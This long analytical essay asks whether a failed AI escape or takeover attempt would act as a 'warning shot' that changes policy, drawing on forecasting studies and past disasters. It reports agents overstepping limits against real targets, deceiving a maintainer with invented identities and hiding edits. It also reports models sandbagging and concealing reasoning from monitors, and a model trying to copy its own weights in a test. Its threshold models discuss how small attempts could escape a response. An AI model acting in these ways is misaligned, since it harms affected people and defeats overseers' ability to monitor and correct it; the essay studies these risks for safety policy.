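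In July 2026, AISI observed AI agents misbehaving outside a simulation. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. The agents were supposed to attack only a simulated network, but AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against harmful cyber activity. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in total against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

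In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade its maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered continuing under another name. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically told to.

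Unlike the patient adversary of the treacherous turn, this agent acted on a public website where anyone could see it, and it tried to hide what it had done only after somebody objected. It was apparently trying to complete the task AISI had given it and showed no sign of a plan to gain lasting power. The incident is therefore much better evidence that a capable AI can act recklessly than that it would attempt a takeover.

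AISI's setup also made the incident more likely. Because of an error in the instructions, some agents believed they could solve the challenge only by going beyond its intended scope, though others misbehaved even when they had what they needed. OpenAI notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet. The programmer Simon Willison wasn't at all surprised that the agents attacked real targets under these conditions. AISI isn't sure when the agents understood that their actions were real.

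The incident gives a rough idea of how much copies of a model differ. Only one of the ten runs with misbehavior involved GPT-5.6 Sol, so Mythos 5 must have misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. Most copies of Mythos 5 therefore stayed within the rules, which supports the argument that many copies make a visible failure likely. But the runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

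OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, appeared to behave much better. Its safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), describes a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own programming tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, quotes OpenAI's claim that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra. But Socket points out that the system card also describes outside tests in which Astra invented identities and attempted simulated attacks on the maintainers of public software.

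OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over the written reasoning that monitors read, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When told to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. OpenAI found this mostly by instructing the model to hide, so the results show that Astra can hide but give little reason to think that it does so by choice. But one would expect fewer flags and less revealing reasoning whether the model had become safer or better at avoiding detection.

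Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. One reason is that tests can miss rare failures. If a model misbehaves in one run in a thousand, a test of 1,000 independent runs has a 37% chance of finding nothing, and a company that then runs the model a million times should expect about a thousand failures. More testing would help catch rare failures, but it would help much less with a model that recognised the tests and behaved well in all of them.

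## What makes a failed attempt a warning shot

People who catch an AI in a failed attempt might take it for a sign of something much worse to come, an ordinary crime, a software fault or a joke. Writers on AI risk usually call such an event a warning shot only if it affects what people think or do, but they disagree about how large the effect has to be.

### Definitions that include the response

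Under one strict definition, a warning shot must change the minds of more than half of the relevant people who had been sceptical or dismissive of existential risk from AI. Under another, a convincing warning shot must leave more than half of policymakers wanting to stop AI development. *Warning Shots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a warning shot as a moment that gives people the clarity they need to change course. In the post's everyday example, the writer ignored a health risk until a routine blood test gave a bad result, and then changed habits almost immediately.

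If an event counts as a warning shot only when it changes people's minds or their course, then people heed every warning shot by definition, and the only uncertainty is whether one will happen. Suppose two people agree that there is a 60% chance of an AI killing a thousand people, and a 10% chance that such a disaster would convert most sceptics. If one of them counts any such disaster as a warning shot and the other counts only a disaster that converts most sceptics, the first will say a warning shot is 60% likely and the second will say 6%, even though they agree on the facts.

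The strict definitions also give odd results. COVID-19 killed millions, but it probably didn't persuade most sceptics that a pandemic could end civilisation, so it would not count as a warning shot for that danger. A very persuasive book might count, even though no incident had occurred.

At the other extreme, *What is a "warning shot"?* notes that some people apply the term to any event caused by AI that inspires concern. By that standard there have already been many, and it is an open question whether they changed anything. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 post, also leaves this question open, because it allows that a warning shot can fail and calls one successful only if it leads to effective action.

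One definition between these extremes requires the people who matter to believe that something far worse is possible, but doesn't require them to act on that belief. We can then ask separately whether an event would produce the belief and whether people who held it would do anything decisive.

People can also agree beforehand on what would alarm them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes borrowing a method from intelligence agencies, in which analysts list the behaviours that would signal a loss of control and separately record which have been documented. In the institute's *Q&A* (2026), the interviewer describes the framework as a roadmap for tracking warning shots and telling policymakers about them in time. An official who agreed last year that a certain behaviour would be alarming can't easily call it trivial once it happens, but he can still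 argue that this case doesn't fit the description. The phrase "an AI resists being shut down" will suggest a minor bug to someone who thinks AI is harmless and a system fighting off a government to someone who fears AI.

### Gwern's argument and the case of Sydney

The writer Gwern argues in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People can observe that a chatbot made a threat or that a program copied a file, but calling either event a warning shot adds a judgement about what a more capable system would do. In Gwern's view, people who say they will worry about AI once they see a warning shot are only saying that they will worry once an event convinces them to.

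The main example is Sydney, a persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on in 2023. Sydney threatened to kill users or report them to the police, and people found this very funny because Sydney plainly couldn't do either. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of Bing, treated the behaviour as a bug to patch. Users made memes of Sydney's outbursts and set them to music, and in August 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen wrote "FREE SYDNEY".

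Gwern thinks the patches fixed nothing fundamental. People later reported similar personas in other models, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and the untuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1, probably because articles and conversations about Sydney had spread across the internet, where developers collect their training data. If so, the later cases are harder to interpret, because a model's imitation of Sydney is weak evidence of how it would behave without that example in its training data.

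Gwern compares Sydney to a small child who coldly threatens to kill an adult. Adults laugh because they know that nearly all such children grow up to be normal. Nobody knows from experience what a threatening chatbot becomes when its developer makes it a thousand times more capable. People who agree on what a transcript says can therefore disagree about whether it is alarming.

Gwern concludes from this that there will be no warning shots, which goes too far, because people can agree on an interpretation, as doctors often agree on a diagnosis. Gwern also uses the term narrowly, for events in which nothing bad happened. If soldiers at a checkpoint fire at a car and kill the people inside, nobody calls it a warning shot. Most writers on AI include disasters, and a disaster with many victims is much harder to laugh at than Sydney. People could still disagree about what it was a warning of. If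 hackers released an AI that did a trillion dollars of damage, many people would see it as a reason to improve cybersecurity, not to worry about AI taking over.

### How far an event should change someone's mind

Bayes' theorem gives a way to calculate how much an observer should learn from an event. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that AI systems are becoming dangerously misaligned. An AI then does something worrying. She thinks this had a 50% chance of happening if the danger is real, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Her new estimate should be

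(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 22%.

She has more than doubled her estimate and still thinks the danger is probably not real. Other observers, with different starting points or different views of the event, end up elsewhere:

| Estimate before the event | Chance of the event if the danger is real | Chance of the event if it is not | Estimate after the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 20% | 2.5% |
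| 10% | 50% | 20% | 22% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 71% |
| 10% | 50% | 45% | 11% |
| 10% | 50% | 1% | 85% |

The observers in the first three rows agree about the evidence and reason correctly, but only one concludes that the danger is probably real. The observer who starts at 10% moves above 50% only if the event is more than nine times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't. For the observer who starts at 1%, the event must be more than 99 times as likely.

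*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* lists being unexpected among the conditions for a successful warning shot, because people don't change their beliefs when they see exactly what they predicted. Surprise alone isn't enough, because an event with a 1% chance of happening whether or not AI is dangerous would surprise people but teach them nothing about the danger.

A clumsy public attempt is, if anything, less likely to come from a patient adversary than from some other kind of AI. It would therefore be strong evidence that reckless AIs exist but only indirect evidence about patient ones, which is awkward for anyone who mainly fears the patient kind.

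The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an attempt to narrow a real disagreement of this kind. For eight weeks in 2023, eleven sceptics, most with excellent forecasting records, debated eleven people concerned about AI. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they still disagreed.

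The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR or a similar group that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning whether this had happened would have closed only about 5% of the gap between the groups, averaged over both possible answers. A positive finding would have raised the sceptics' estimate from about 0.1% to 1%, still far below the other group's. A series of AI disasters that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage would have raised it only to 0.25%.

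Those figures probably understate how much the sceptics would learn, because they measure the chance of a catastrophe and not belief in the danger. An observer may decide both that AI is more dangerous than she thought and that people will now deal with it. The concerned group's estimate would have fallen after the disasters, mostly because they expected a strong reaction. Real events had already had this effect. Of the six in that group who lowered their estimates during the study, three cited the growing attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

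Both groups also said they would learn a lot from whether their peers became more worried. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this is probably because people take it as a sign of new information when someone they trust changes their mind. Whether an event becomes a warning shot could therefore depend partly on whether a few respected people treat it as one, as well as on how serious it is.

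### Hard cases

A trained model is made up of numbers called weights, and anyone who has them can run the model. If a model were caught copying its own weights to an unauthorised computer, many AI safety researchers would consider this about as clear a warning as one could hope for, because a model with many copies is difficult to switch off. An official who doesn't know this argument may see only that something odd happened at a company and that the company fixed it. A new weapon or an attack on a power grid would probably alarm the official more, even if it revealed much less about the AI's own aims.

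The circumstances also matter. In an artificial experiment, Anthropic found that Claude would sometimes try to steal its own weights when given an easy opportunity, although it wasn't capable of succeeding. Critics replied that the scenario was contrived, because it showed Anthropic behaving badly and made escape unrealistically easy. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* treats results from such stress tests as an urgent warning, but says they don't mean the models people use have malicious objectives. These positions are compatible, since a test can show what a model might do without showing that it is already doing it.

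An attempt in ordinary use would be more convincing, especially if the model exploited a newly discovered security flaw or coordinated with other copies of itself. The developer could learn more by letting the attempt appear to succeed inside a sealed copy of its network and watching what the model did next. If the model then tried to obtain a biological weapon, it would be hard to believe that it was only making a backup.

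If AI helped cause a pandemic, its part might be disputed. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* points out that scientists still don't know where the 1918 influenza or COVID-19 came from. Showing that AI had helped someone design a virus would be harder still, because the virus might bear no trace of AI's help. The company that ran the model might have records, but perhaps only of conversations its filters flagged as dangerous, and filters that failed to stop a conversation may also have failed to flag it. The company might also prefer to conceal the misuse. A careful attacker could spread the work over several accounts and models, or avoid monitored models altogether.

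An attack is a weaker warning when people are unsure whether AI caused it. Suppose an observer would raise her estimate of some danger from 10% to 40% if she learned that AI was essential to the attack. If she thinks there is only a 30% chance that it was, she should raise her estimate to 19%. A natural pandemic could also work as a warning shot if most people wrongly blamed it on AI.

**A failed attempt looks like a software fault.** Suppose an agent deletes part of a monitoring log. If 999 of every 1,000 such deletions are accidents and one is meant to hide something, an engineer who knows nothing else should put the chance of concealment at 0.1%. If she then learns that the agent had just broken a rule, and that timing is 100 times as likely with concealment as with an accident, the chance rises to about 9%. That is enough to justify an investigation, but few companies would announce the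 suspicion publicly. If the deletion was an attempt at concealment and she closes the case, it becomes an unnoticed failure, however serious it was.

It is also harder to find the cause of a failure in an AI system than in other machines. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe. The cabin's pure oxygen and flammable materials made the fire worse. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that nobody can yet trace an AI's behaviour to its cause, so developers retrain the model until the behaviour is rare. Retraining may remove the evidence without explaining the behaviour, and a harmless explanation remains plausible because nobody has established the real cause.

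### The Lemoine effect

In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, and many people ridiculed him. Yudkowsky and Soares name a general pattern after him in *The Lemoine Effect*, another page of their supplement. The most easily alarmed person raises each alarm about AI too early, and others rightly dismiss it. When the technology improves and the alarm might be justified, it is hard to raise again because society has learned not to take it seriously.

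For decades, science fiction treated a machine's claim to have feelings as a momentous event. When language models began to make such claims, they were very weak evidence, because the models had learned to imitate humans, who say they have feelings all the time. Yudkowsky and Soares think deception and escape attempts have also first appeared in a form that is easy to dismiss. Bing's chatbot wrote about engineering deadly viruses and obtaining nuclear access codes, and an automated research system from the Japanese company Sakana AI tried to change its own code to give itself more time. These systems were too weak to be dangerous, and Yudkowsky and Soares think researchers have got used to such behaviour. They expect that slightly more competent escape attempts won't be news either.

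People can also become used to something without an early false alarm, if no single step is big enough for everyone to notice. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* gives the example of armed robots, which audiences have learned to fear from films. Drones that dropped tear gas in 2018 and 2024 caused regional outrage but no lasting response. In April 2026, Ukraine captured a Russian position using only unmanned machines, and the media cover such assaults mainly as defence industry news.

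Some of this indifference is reasonable. Three independent events like the first, each two and a half times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, should raise the observer's estimate from 10% to 63%. But the events may share one harmless explanation. If she has good reason to think models make threats because their training data includes science fiction, she will expect more threats whether or not AI is dangerous, and the next one should barely change her estimate. She would be wrong to keep using that explanation after the behaviour changed, for example if a model stopped talking about escape and quietly began to prepare for it.

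Yudkowsky and Soares overstate the effect by applying it to all alarms about AI. The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos alarmed policymakers in 2026, even though people had warned for years that AI would help hackers. An alarm seems easier to raise again when the new evidence is an ability that experts can test than when it depends on what a model wants or feels.

### Learning about strong systems from weak ones

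People might learn little about superintelligence even from a disaster that nobody could ignore. If the AI responsible is weak, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, people may conclude only that weak AIs are dangerous. In one of their examples, a terrorist "jailbreaks" a model, or tricks it into ignoring its rules, so that it will help him make a biological weapon. The AI companies then argue that the trick worked only because the model was too stupid to see through it, and that the answer is to build smarter models.

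The companies might be right about the trick, since many faults come from a lack of ability and disappear as AI improves. That is why the engineers in Bostrom's story are so confident. But a fault that comes from an AI's aims gets more dangerous as the AI improves. If an AI attacked the electricity grid and failed because it cut the power to its own data centre, the attack would still show that it was hostile, however foolish the mistake. A more capable AI with the same aims would protect its own power supply first.

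A failed attack also gives people some reason to feel safer. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that AIs will try to take over and a 50% chance that they would succeed if they tried, so she puts the chance of a takeover at 5%. She then watches an attempt collapse within hours. She might now put the chance of another attempt at 60% and its chance of success at 8%, which leaves her overall estimate at about 5%. Her new view of AIs' intentions is reasonable, but she is probably too confident in the defences, because the AIs that fail in public are likely to be the most careless.

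However, an AI that visibly acted against its own operators would be hard to explain away. People could not blame a terrorist if no human had wanted the attack, or a contrived test if it happened in ordinary use, and role-play would be a poor explanation for weeks of careful concealment. Such an event might have only a 1% chance if AI were not dangerously misaligned, as in the last row of the table, and would raise the observer's probability of dangerous misalignment from 10% to 85%. It would also weaken the Lemoine effect, since the reasons people gave for dismissing earlier incidents would not apply.

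Real incidents rarely remove every excuse. The agent that tried to deceive a software maintainer in AISI's 2026 exercise, for example, seemed only to be pursuing the task AISI had given it. An incident that left no excuse would require an AI capable enough to act against its operators over a long period but careless enough to let them find out. The reply is therefore a good answer to the claim that no event could convince people, but it gives much less assurance that a convincing event will come before an AI can win.

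## What a decisive response requires

People can conclude that AI is dangerous and still do nothing that would stop an adversary. After a failed attempt, a government might hold hearings and publish a code of practice but leave every dangerous system running. How much people would have to do to stop it depends on the adversary's goals and where it is running.

### Four levels of response

| Response | Who can order it | What it stops | What it leaves |
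|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing one model | Its developer, perhaps within hours | That model, if no copies have escaped | Its successors and other companies' models |
| A pause by one developer | The same company | New models from that company | Rivals, who may overtake it |
| Binding national law | A legislature, usually over months or years | Dangerous development in one country | Developers abroad |
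| An international halt or joint defence | Several governments acting together | New models in every country that complies, or a known adversary | Secret projects and undiscovered copies |

A more ambitious response isn't always more decisive. If an AI cares only about its own future and has no copies outside its developer's computers, withdrawing it ends its chances of success, and a treaty would add nothing. If it has already copied itself onto unknown computers, a worldwide ban on training new models could leave it running. Governments would then have to work together to find and shut down the copies, if that is technically possible.

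Withdrawal does little against an AI that expects successors with similar goals, as in Bostrom's example. A pause hurts such an AI only if the developer uses the time to work out what went wrong and changes how it trains its models. If the developer restarts the same training after two months, it has only delayed the successor by two months.

A pause by one company also leaves its rivals free to continue. Suppose five developers each have an independent 10% chance of building an AI that takes over. The chance of at least one takeover is then 41%. If one developer stops permanently, the chance falls only to 34%, and it falls by less if the others hurry to win its customers. A national law does more than one company's pause if most of the leading developers are in one country, but it takes longer, and lawmakers may write it to cover only the kind of accident that has just happened.

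### Eight conditions for a warning shot to work

An international halt needs the most agreement, so it also needs the most persuasive event. A warning shot that led to one would have to meet roughly eight conditions:

- **Likely:** it has to happen at all.
- **Timely:** it happens while people can still prevent something worse.
- **Visceral:** it makes a strong impression.
- **Sudden:** people experience it as a single moment and don't get used to it gradually.
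- **Unexpected:** it goes well beyond what people already thought possible.
- **Attributed to AI:** people believe AI caused it, whether or not they are right.
- **Backlash:** people turn against further AI development instead of wanting more of it.
- **Response available:** somebody has a workable policy ready and is in a position to press for it.

The table gives rough judgements on three kinds of event that people often expect to serve as warnings. It leaves out whether a response would be available, which depends more on earlier preparation than on the event.

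| Condition | Pandemic caused with AI's help | Military uses of AI | AI-assisted attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Plausible | Already happening | Very plausible |
| Timely | Doubtful | Probably | Probably |
| Visceral | Yes | Only if people see it | Yes, if it disrupts daily life |
| Sudden | Yes | Mostly not | Doubtful |
| Unexpected | Yes | Doubtful | Only if unusually severe |
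| Attributed to AI | Doubtful | Varies | Probably |
| Backlash | Doubtful | Unlikely | Doubtful |

A pandemic would frighten people, but the response might help AI development. Researchers would use AI to look for treatments, and companies might use the outbreak to argue for faster progress, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's example. A severe pandemic could also keep governments too busy to think about AI policy while development continued at nearly full speed.

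Military uses of AI are spreading so gradually that they may never cause a single moment of alarm. The American military has been developing its Maven Smart System since 2017, and an estimated 80,000 personnel now use it. Image recognition made selecting targets about ten times faster, and language models have since made it another five times faster. Much of this work is secret, and the officers who see it tend to want more of it. A country that discovered a rival had a similar system would probably try to build a better one.

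Footage of armed robots controlling a crowd would be harder to ignore, but people might blame the police or the manufacturer rather than the AI developers. Robots also save soldiers' lives in war. Ukraine's General Staff credits them with reducing casualties among its personnel by up to 30%, so voters elsewhere may demand the same machines for their own armies. A leap in drone software, such as one that let a single drone defeat ten, might alarm officials even if the public never noticed. But the governments most likely to want restraint would be those that had fallen behind, and they would want it only if their spies could tell them how far behind they were.

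Attacks on infrastructure probably have a better chance of working as warnings, because disruption of daily life seems to alarm people more than the technical skill behind an attack. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company stopped the flow and drivers rushed to buy petrol. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours but made little lasting impression outside the security profession.

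But people already expect more cyberattacks, and the obvious remedy is to give defenders better AI. Anthropic made this argument in 2025 after disrupting a hacking campaign that had used its own model. If the attacker were a hostile state, people would probably be angry at that state and largely ignore the technology.

Some advocates of a halt conclude that there may never be a warning shot that produces an adequate response, and that governments shouldn't wait for one. That is plausible for these events, but none of them is an AI attempting a takeover on its own behalf. Such an attempt would leave no hostile state to blame. Lesser responses also don't need to meet the backlash condition, since a developer can withdraw a model or change its training even if the public isn't hostile to AI.

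Even an AI that killed people on its own initiative might cause more confusion than alarm. For example, an AI in charge of intensive-care equipment might kill several thousand patients because it calculates that this would minimise cost and suffering. The news might emerge one hospital at a time, and one hospital might blame a power cut while another blames a faulty software update. Their lawyers would prefer whichever explanation protected them. By the time investigators found the cause, much of the public would have settled on a different one or lost interest, and some people might be arguing about end-of-life care instead.

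### Multiplying the conditions

Even if each condition is fairly likely, an event may be unlikely to meet them all. Suppose there is a 90% chance that people notice a failed attempt, a 60% chance that they attribute it to AI, a 50% chance that they see it as a sign of a general danger, and a 40% chance that they act on it in time. If these steps are independent, the chance of an effective response is

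0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 ≈ 11%.

An adversary that agreed with this figure would have little reason to be careful. In the earlier threshold model, an AI that values holding off 40% as much as success would need only about a 7% chance of success to justify an attempt.

The steps are unlikely to be independent, though. When an attack kills a thousand people, more people notice it, investigators also try harder to trace it, and politicians find it harder to ignore. Suppose half of all failed attempts are large and half are small:

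| | Noticed | Attributed to AI | Seen as a general danger | Acted on in time | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large attempt | 100% | 90% | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| Small attempt | 80% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0.5% |

The average for each step is unchanged, but the average chance of a response is now about 25%, more than twice the original figure. The adversary's threshold rises from 7% to about 14%. The table also shows that small attempts carry almost no risk, which would be more useful to an adversary that can choose the size of its attempts.

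Some of the steps may also conflict. A careful inquiry makes people more likely to correctly blame AI, but the opportunity to act may pass before the inquiry ends.

People may get more than one chance to respond. If each failed attempt has an independent 11% chance of producing an effective response, five failed attempts have a 44% chance of producing at least one, and ten have a 68% chance. Repetition helps less if the same obstacle prevents a response every time. Suppose there is a 75% chance that governments cannot respond to any such event, and a 25% chance that they respond to each one 43% of the time. A single failed attempt still has an 11% chance of producing a response, but ten raise the chance only to about 25%. Repetition could help more than this if people learned from each event, or less if they got used to them.

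The adversary gets repeated chances too. If each attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding, and each failure has an 11% chance of producing a decisive response, the response comes before a takeover only about 49% of the time. If each failure instead has a 25% chance of producing a response, it comes first about 70% of the time. Relying on repeated warnings is therefore much safer when attempts have very little chance of success.

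### When shocks change the law

Political scientists have studied why some shocks change the law and others don't. John Kingdon argued in the 1980s that major policy changes usually happen when three separate developments coincide: officials recognise a problem, specialists have a workable proposal, and the political mood allows action. He called such a moment a *policy window*. It can close quickly if the public loses interest, the officials change, or politicians feel they have already done enough.

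In Kingdon's account, advocates have often promoted a proposal for years while waiting for a problem to attach it to. After a failed AI attack, advocates of an international halt would have a proposal ready, but so would companies that sell defensive AI and officials who want to stay ahead of China. The attack might make a new law possible without determining which law passes. In a crisis, proposals that look easy have an advantage over those that don't, such as an international halt.

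Thomas Birkland studied *focusing events*, which are sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that the response depends greatly on who is organised to use the attention. Scientists and engineers used earthquakes to press for prevention. No comparable group did this after hurricanes, and Congress focused more on relief. A shock can also end a long deadlock, as when Congress passed an oil pollution law the year after the Exxon Valdez spill of 1989.

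Many failed attempts by an AI wouldn't be focusing events in Birkland's sense. If a developer catches its model trying to escape, the public may find out only months later, in a technical report that describes the problem as solved. By then, outsiders have little chance to offer a different explanation.

This research also suggests that preparation would help most by making people more likely to act in time. In the calculation above, doubling the chance that they did so, perhaps by agreeing on a plan beforehand, would raise the chance of a response from 11% to 22%. Making certain that people noticed the attempt would raise it only to 12%.

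### Whether an open attack would unite people

Optimists can accept all this for minor incidents and still expect a stronger response to an open attack. AI is hard to regulate because many people profit from it, but hardly anyone would profit from being conquered by it. The company that built the attacker, its investors and rival governments would all have reason to resist. People may also overreact to AI, since they seem to mind deaths caused by self-driving cars much more than those caused by human drivers.

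People can also switch quickly from not fighting to fighting, because each person's willingness depends on what others do. Suppose ten governments would each join a halt once a certain number of others had joined, and those numbers run from zero to nine. The government that needs no others joins first, then the one that needs one other, and so on until all ten have joined. If the first government instead needs one other, none of them join. The two situations look almost identical beforehand, so inaction today is weak evidence about what would happen after an attack that persuaded one government to act.

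Pessimists reply that a state that holds back loses out to its rivals. Suppose a government in an AI race assigns a value of 10 to both sides stopping, 7 to only its rival stopping, 4 to neither stopping, and 0 to stopping alone. It should stop only if it thinks there is more than a 57% chance that its rival will stop too. If it concludes from an attack that racing is far more dangerous than it thought, and lowers the 7 to 3 and the 4 to 1, a 13% chance is enough. But it could also conclude that it urgently needs better AI for its own defence. Continuing would then look more attractive than before the attack, and the government would want more assurance that its rival will stop.

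Pessimists also worry that campaigners who expect a disaster to persuade people may neglect the slow work of explaining the danger beforehand, and that without this explanation people won't understand the disaster when it comes. However, campaigners can prepare for a policy window without hoping for a disaster, and much of the work is the same either way.

Another view is that failures matter more to engineers than to politicians. Developers already have reasons to want safe systems, but they can't foresee every fault from theory, so a detailed record of a real failure may help them more than public anger would. This is a good argument for faults that engineers can reproduce and fix, but a much weaker one if the AI was hiding its aims and its successor hides them better.

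The optimists are probably right that people would want to resist an attack they recognised. Their argument is strongest for an attack so open that nobody could doubt who was responsible, but a strategic adversary would avoid such an attack unless it expected to win. The argument gives less reason to expect a strong reaction to an ambiguous failure, which would be less risky for the adversary.

### What forecasters expect

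A 2023 Forecasting Research Institute study of sceptics and people concerned about AI risk found that one of the main sources of disagreement was how adequately society would respond. One sceptic thought humans had "a far stronger collective sense of self preservation" than the concerned group seemed to believe. The sceptics also thought it more likely that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, because of cost, a collective decision or some other reason. Their median estimate was 20%, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

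The concerned participants expected some responses to matter far more than others. The table's last two columns give their median estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event (concerned) | Chance of the event (sceptics) | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American law requires testing of AI before deployment | 80% | 10% | 21% | 21% |
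| A developer tries to disable a costly AI that has sought power | 30% | 5% | 30% | 18% |
| Governments enforce an international pause of at least six months | 5% | 3% | 9% | 22% |
| Corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level or less | 12% | 5% | 10% | 26% |

A testing law made no difference to the participants' median estimate of the risk, while an international pause was associated with less than half the risk. A world that agreed to a pause would probably also be more careful in other ways, so the pause may not account for the whole difference. The participants thought an attempt to disable an AI would be a bad sign, presumably because it would mean an AI had sought power. These forecasts came from at most eleven people, who spent no more than ten minutes on each question.

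The concerned group's median estimate of the risk after two increasingly deadly AI disasters fell from 37% in a ten-minute forecast to 17% when participants spent about an hour on the question. That was below their 23% estimate for a world without such disasters. With the extra time, the sceptics' median rose from 0.3% to 1.3%. The concerned participants also disagreed widely, with one giving 90% and another 6%. So even people who agree that AI is dangerous are far from agreeing on whether a disaster would make the world safer.

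In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for events from which forecasters could learn most about the risk of human extinction from AI. They turned interviews with 24 people into 75 questions, which they put to eight forecasters with excellent records. The most informative question was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and people would respond ineffectually. On average, knowing the answer would be worth about 6% as much as knowing for certain whether AI would cause extinction. The figure for the best of the popular questions they took from forecasting websites was 0.3%.

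The high score suggests that the forecasters cared about the response as well as the deaths, but the question combines the two, so we can't tell from the score how much each matters. McCaslin and colleagues also asked about two warning shots without specifying whether people's response would be effective. One was AI taking away basic rights on a large scale, for example by preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. It scored 3.6%. The other, in which developers have to try to disable or destroy an AI that has sought power, scored 1.6%.

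The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports more recent forecasts, collected in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Forecasters with strong records gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. Both the experts and the skilled forecasters gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. For the experts, that implies roughly a 16% chance of such an event by 2031.

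Both groups gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The experts therefore think this is much more likely than AI causing a major disaster by then, so they evidently don't expect governments to wait for a disaster before acting. But restricting a single release is a weak response against a strategic adversary, because the developer can still use the model internally and train the next one.

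Forecasters who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that dangerous abilities had already arrived. Those who expected it later thought voluntary restraint by companies would take the place of government action. If the later group is right, a sensible decision by one developer could delay a law binding all developers.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a catastrophe in which AI leads to the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert gave this a 2% chance of happening by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and a 10% chance if it progresses rapidly. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to bring protective laws before anything on that scale could happen. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave governments and society less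 time to adapt.

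## How societies responded to earlier disasters and near misses

People on both sides of the argument over whether humanity would respond to a failed AI attack appeal to history. Optimists can point to how much safer flying and nuclear power became after accidents, and pessimists to how little COVID-19 changed the rules on risky virus research. The cases differ in how fast people acted and whether their actions addressed the cause of the disaster.

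### Accidents that engineers could explain

On 27 January 1967, a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. They couldn't open the hatch without first venting the cabin, and the vent controls were behind the fire. NASA fitted a hatch that opened outward in seconds, took out much of the flammable material and stopped filling the cabin with pure oxygen on the launch pad. It sent astronauts into space again in October 1968, and six of its seven attempts to land people on the moon succeeded.

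In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use this case to argue that people learn from a failure only when they are already close to success, as NASA was with a spacecraft its engineers fully understood. Their other example is American aviation, where fatal accidents stay below one per 20 million flight hours.

Airlines were slower to learn from near misses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a hill in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the ground on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. In 1976, NASA began running a confidential system that let pilots from any airline report such incidents.

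A near miss also preceded the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In March 1979, a valve stuck open, and the operators misunderstood their instruments and cut the flow of cooling water. Part of the reactor's core melted, although little radiation escaped. The same kind of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at a plant in Ohio, where the operators made the same mistake, but that reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the company that built both reactors urged the company to send out clearer instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the accident.

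After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission reported within about seven months, and by the end of the year the industry had set up an institute to inspect plants and improve training. These measures dealt directly with the cause. Utilities had already been cancelling reactors since the mid-1970s, although some people credit the accident with stopping the growth of nuclear power in the United States.

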